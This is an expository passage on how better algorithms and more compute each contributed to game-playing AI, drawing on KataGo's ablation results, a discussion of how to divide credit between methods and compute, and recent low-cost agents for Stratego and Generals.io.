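*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) gives the most detailed account of how much compute and better methods contributed, using a third program, KataGo, which learns Go from self-play with tree search, as AlphaZero does. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, trained on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years. In 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo, KataGo won between 60% and 64% of the games.

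This is a compute-equivalent gain of about 50. To find out where the gain came from, Wu ran shorter training runs of about two days, each without one of the improvements, and measured how much longer the agent needed to reach the same rating.

| Improvement | Kind | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the amount of search from move to move | General | 1.37 |
| Forcing some search of unlikely moves, then removing it from the training target | General | 1.25 |
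| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | General | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply as well as the move | General | 1.30 |
| Predicting the final score and who owns each point | Go-specific | 1.65 |
| Extra inputs such as ladders, and shortcuts at the end of games | Go-specific | 1.55 |

The first improvement resolves a conflict between the policy and the value function. A policy learns best from deep searches, but a value function needs many finished games, because each game supplies only one result. KataGo therefore ran a full search of 600 positions on a quarter of its moves and a quick search of 100 on the rest, and trained only on the moves with a full search. That averages 225 positions per move, so the program could play about 2.7 times as many games as with 600 on every move. (After two days of the main run, Wu raised the limits to 1,000 and 200.)

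Training the network to predict who will own each point helps correct its mistakes. If a player loses because the network misjudged one corner, the result shows only that something was wrong, whereas the final ownership shows where. These targets are specific to Go, but Wu suggests that whenever a result depends on several smaller outcomes, a network should learn faster if it predicts those as well.

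Multiplied together, the four general improvements give a gain of about 3.6 times, and the two Go-specific ones about 2.6 times. Most of the measured saving therefore came from methods that could work in other games. Knowledge of Go also reduced the compute KataGo needed, although AlphaGo Zero had shown that a program could do without it.

The six improvements together give a factor of about 9, far short of 50. Wu thinks their true effect is larger, because the tests were short and several of the improvements helped more as training went on. Other differences between the programs probably explain some of the remaining gap. For example, KataGo started with a small, fast network and moved to larger ones in stages. The factor of 50 is also approximate, since Wu estimated both programs' compute from the number and size of their network evaluations.

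KataGo is strong evidence that AlphaGo Zero's methods were far from the most efficient possible. Two years later, a team with one-fiftieth of a large laboratory's compute could match ELF OpenGo, a replication of AlphaGo Zero. The KataGo version that beat ELF OpenGo took 513 GPU-days to train. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that later, stronger KataGo networks took over 15,000. KataGo's developers therefore used the better methods both to reach the old level with less compute and to get stronger play from a large amount of it.

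### Why a percentage split misleads

If better methods and more compute both helped, their effects multiply, so it is hard to say what share of the success belongs to each. Alex Irpan attempts such a division with his 60–40 split in favour of hardware.

Imagine a project with a method that is ten times as efficient as the old one and a cluster that supplies 1,000 times as much compute. Together they have the effect of 10,000 times as much compute with the old method. The gain from each factor then depends on which one comes first:

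- **Method first:** the total rises from 1 to 10, then compute raises it to 10,000. The method added 9 units, or less than 0.1% of the increase.
- **Compute first:** the total rises from 1 to 1,000, then the method raises it to 10,000. The method added 9,000 units, or 90% of the increase.

A logarithmic scale removes this problem because each tenfold increase counts as one step, regardless of the order in which the increases occur. The method accounts for one step and compute for three, so the method's share is a quarter.

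But a project can fail completely without a method that has only a quarter share. Suppose that beating the world champion takes the equivalent of 5,000 units. The project would have only 1,000 without the method and only 10 without the extra compute, so it would lose in either case. Because the project needed both, the whole result could be credited to either one.

If the champion were weaker and 500 units were enough, the compute alone would have sufficed. The method would be just as efficient, but unnecessary because the task would be easier. A percentage doesn't account for this difference in difficulty.

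In the harder case, a team without the method could still win by buying five times as much compute as the project had. The method was therefore indispensable in practice only if no one could have paid for that much.

Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while better methods made image recognition about 25 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in what they call effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for about 20% of that increase. But Hernandez and Brown were unsure whether hardware or algorithms had contributed more, because they thought 25 was probably too low.

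Their main reason was that this kind of measurement starts only after someone has reached a given level of skill, so it leaves out whatever made that first success possible. For example, they suggested that DeepMind's early Atari method, scaled up to play Go, might have needed at least 1,000 times as much compute to reach AlphaGo's level. That figure is a guess, but it concerns the most important part of the question. The measured gains of 5, 8 and 50 all describe improvements to systems that already worked.

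The compute-equivalent gain from a better method can be infinite. On DMLab-30, the best score of the older method, A3C, was only about half of IMPALA's. If A3C had levelled off permanently, no amount of extra compute would have brought it to IMPALA's score, so the gain would be infinite. The gain would be finite, but possibly enormous, if A3C was still improving slowly.

### Gains that grow with scale

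The invented example assumes that the method is ten times as efficient at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption for language models and found that it fails for the most valuable improvement, the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, they estimated a roughly 350-fold efficiency gain for the early transformer.

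Most other improvements had the same small effect at every scale. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a total gain of 21.7, but the combined improvements achieved only 7.9. Wu's product of six factors could be wrong for the same reason, because Wu removed each improvement from the complete program but did not test every combination.

The choice of starting point can even determine whether methods seem to improve. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger models of one modern design, a transformer that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Compared with ordinary transformers, the design is about twice as efficient at every size, so the series shows no progress. Compared with LSTMs, the same series appears to become 63% more efficient every year, because the design's advantage over LSTMs grows with model size even though the design itself stays the same.

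The largest figures are uncertain. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so the estimate for 2023 extends the trend far beyond the data. Better settings for the LSTMs might also narrow the gap.

Games show signs of a similar effect. Three of KataGo's four general improvements made little difference early in training and more later on. The language-model figures should not be applied to OpenAI Five, but because an LSTM held most of its parameters, they do raise the question of whether another architecture would have worked better. OpenAI's small ablations could not have revealed an alternative that helps only at full scale.

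When a method's benefit depends on the amount of compute, even a logarithmic scale can't divide the credit cleanly between them. Suppose the method in the example doubles efficiency on a small cluster and improves it tenfold on the large one. The method alone gives a factor of 2 and the compute alone a factor of 1,000, which multiply to 2,000. The total gain is 10,000, and the remaining factor of 5 appears only when the project has both.

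These findings weaken the claim that existing algorithms were enough, because a team that keeps an inferior method may lose more as its budget grows. They also support the case for compute, because researchers with small budgets may not notice that a method is good. Sutskever made this point as part of his argument in 2017, when he expected large experiments to reveal the missing ideas.

### Strong agents on small budgets

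Superhuman game-playing agents have recently become much cheaper to train. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, an agent for the board game Stratego that cost a few thousand dollars to train. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways, and learns the identity of an enemy piece only when two pieces fight. Ataraxos played a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful player in the game's history, and won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

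DeepMind's 2022 agent for the same game had not reached the level of the best humans. Ataraxos used about 1/500 of that agent's compute cost and 1/30 of its self-play games. Playing fewer games explains a factor of 30, so the remaining factor of about 17 must come from a lower compute cost for playing and learning from each game. The team wrote a simulator that runs on graphics processors to reduce that cost.

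To stop self-play from cycling, Sokota and colleagues use a penalty that keeps the policy close to random play. Their main change to the learning method was to start with a strong penalty and large updates, then reduce both together, so that the agent learns quickly at first and stabilizes later. They also train only on the moves that turned out much better or worse than expected, which made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast and, to their surprise, improved the final level of play.

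Ataraxos is evidence that better methods matter, since it achieved a better result with a much smaller budget. Still, many of its parts are familiar, including PPO's clipped probability ratio and search during play. Compute also mattered. In a single test run without distributed training, which gave the agent less computing power, its rating was substantially lower throughout.

A low price also doesn't imply that the agent needed little computation by 2019 standards. Ataraxos trained for a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training, so the upper limit is about 112 PFLOP/s-days. That figure isn't directly comparable with Rerun's 150 PFLOP/s-days, because real programs stay well below a chip's limit and Rerun's figure covers only the network updates. But the two are close enough to suggest that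 better hardware explains much of the price difference between a project like OpenAI's and one like this.

The 2026 agent for Generals.io points more towards existing algorithms. Straka and colleagues trained it with PPO only against its current self, whereas OpenAI Five sometimes played older versions of itself. They did refine the method. As in Ataraxos, the agent learned only from the moves with the largest advantages, which halved the time per round of training. In matches it used a running average of its parameters from recent training, which played consistently better than the latest version.

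Much of the saving came from a new simulator. Rewriting the game's software made it run 78 times as fast as the researchers' earlier simulator on the same 64-thread processor. Moving it to a graphics processor made it another 63 times as fast, for a total factor of about 4,900. These speeds are for random moves without a neural network, so training gained less. A comparison of compute with learning algorithms leaves out the gain from rewriting the software, although a small team may be unable to train such an agent without it.
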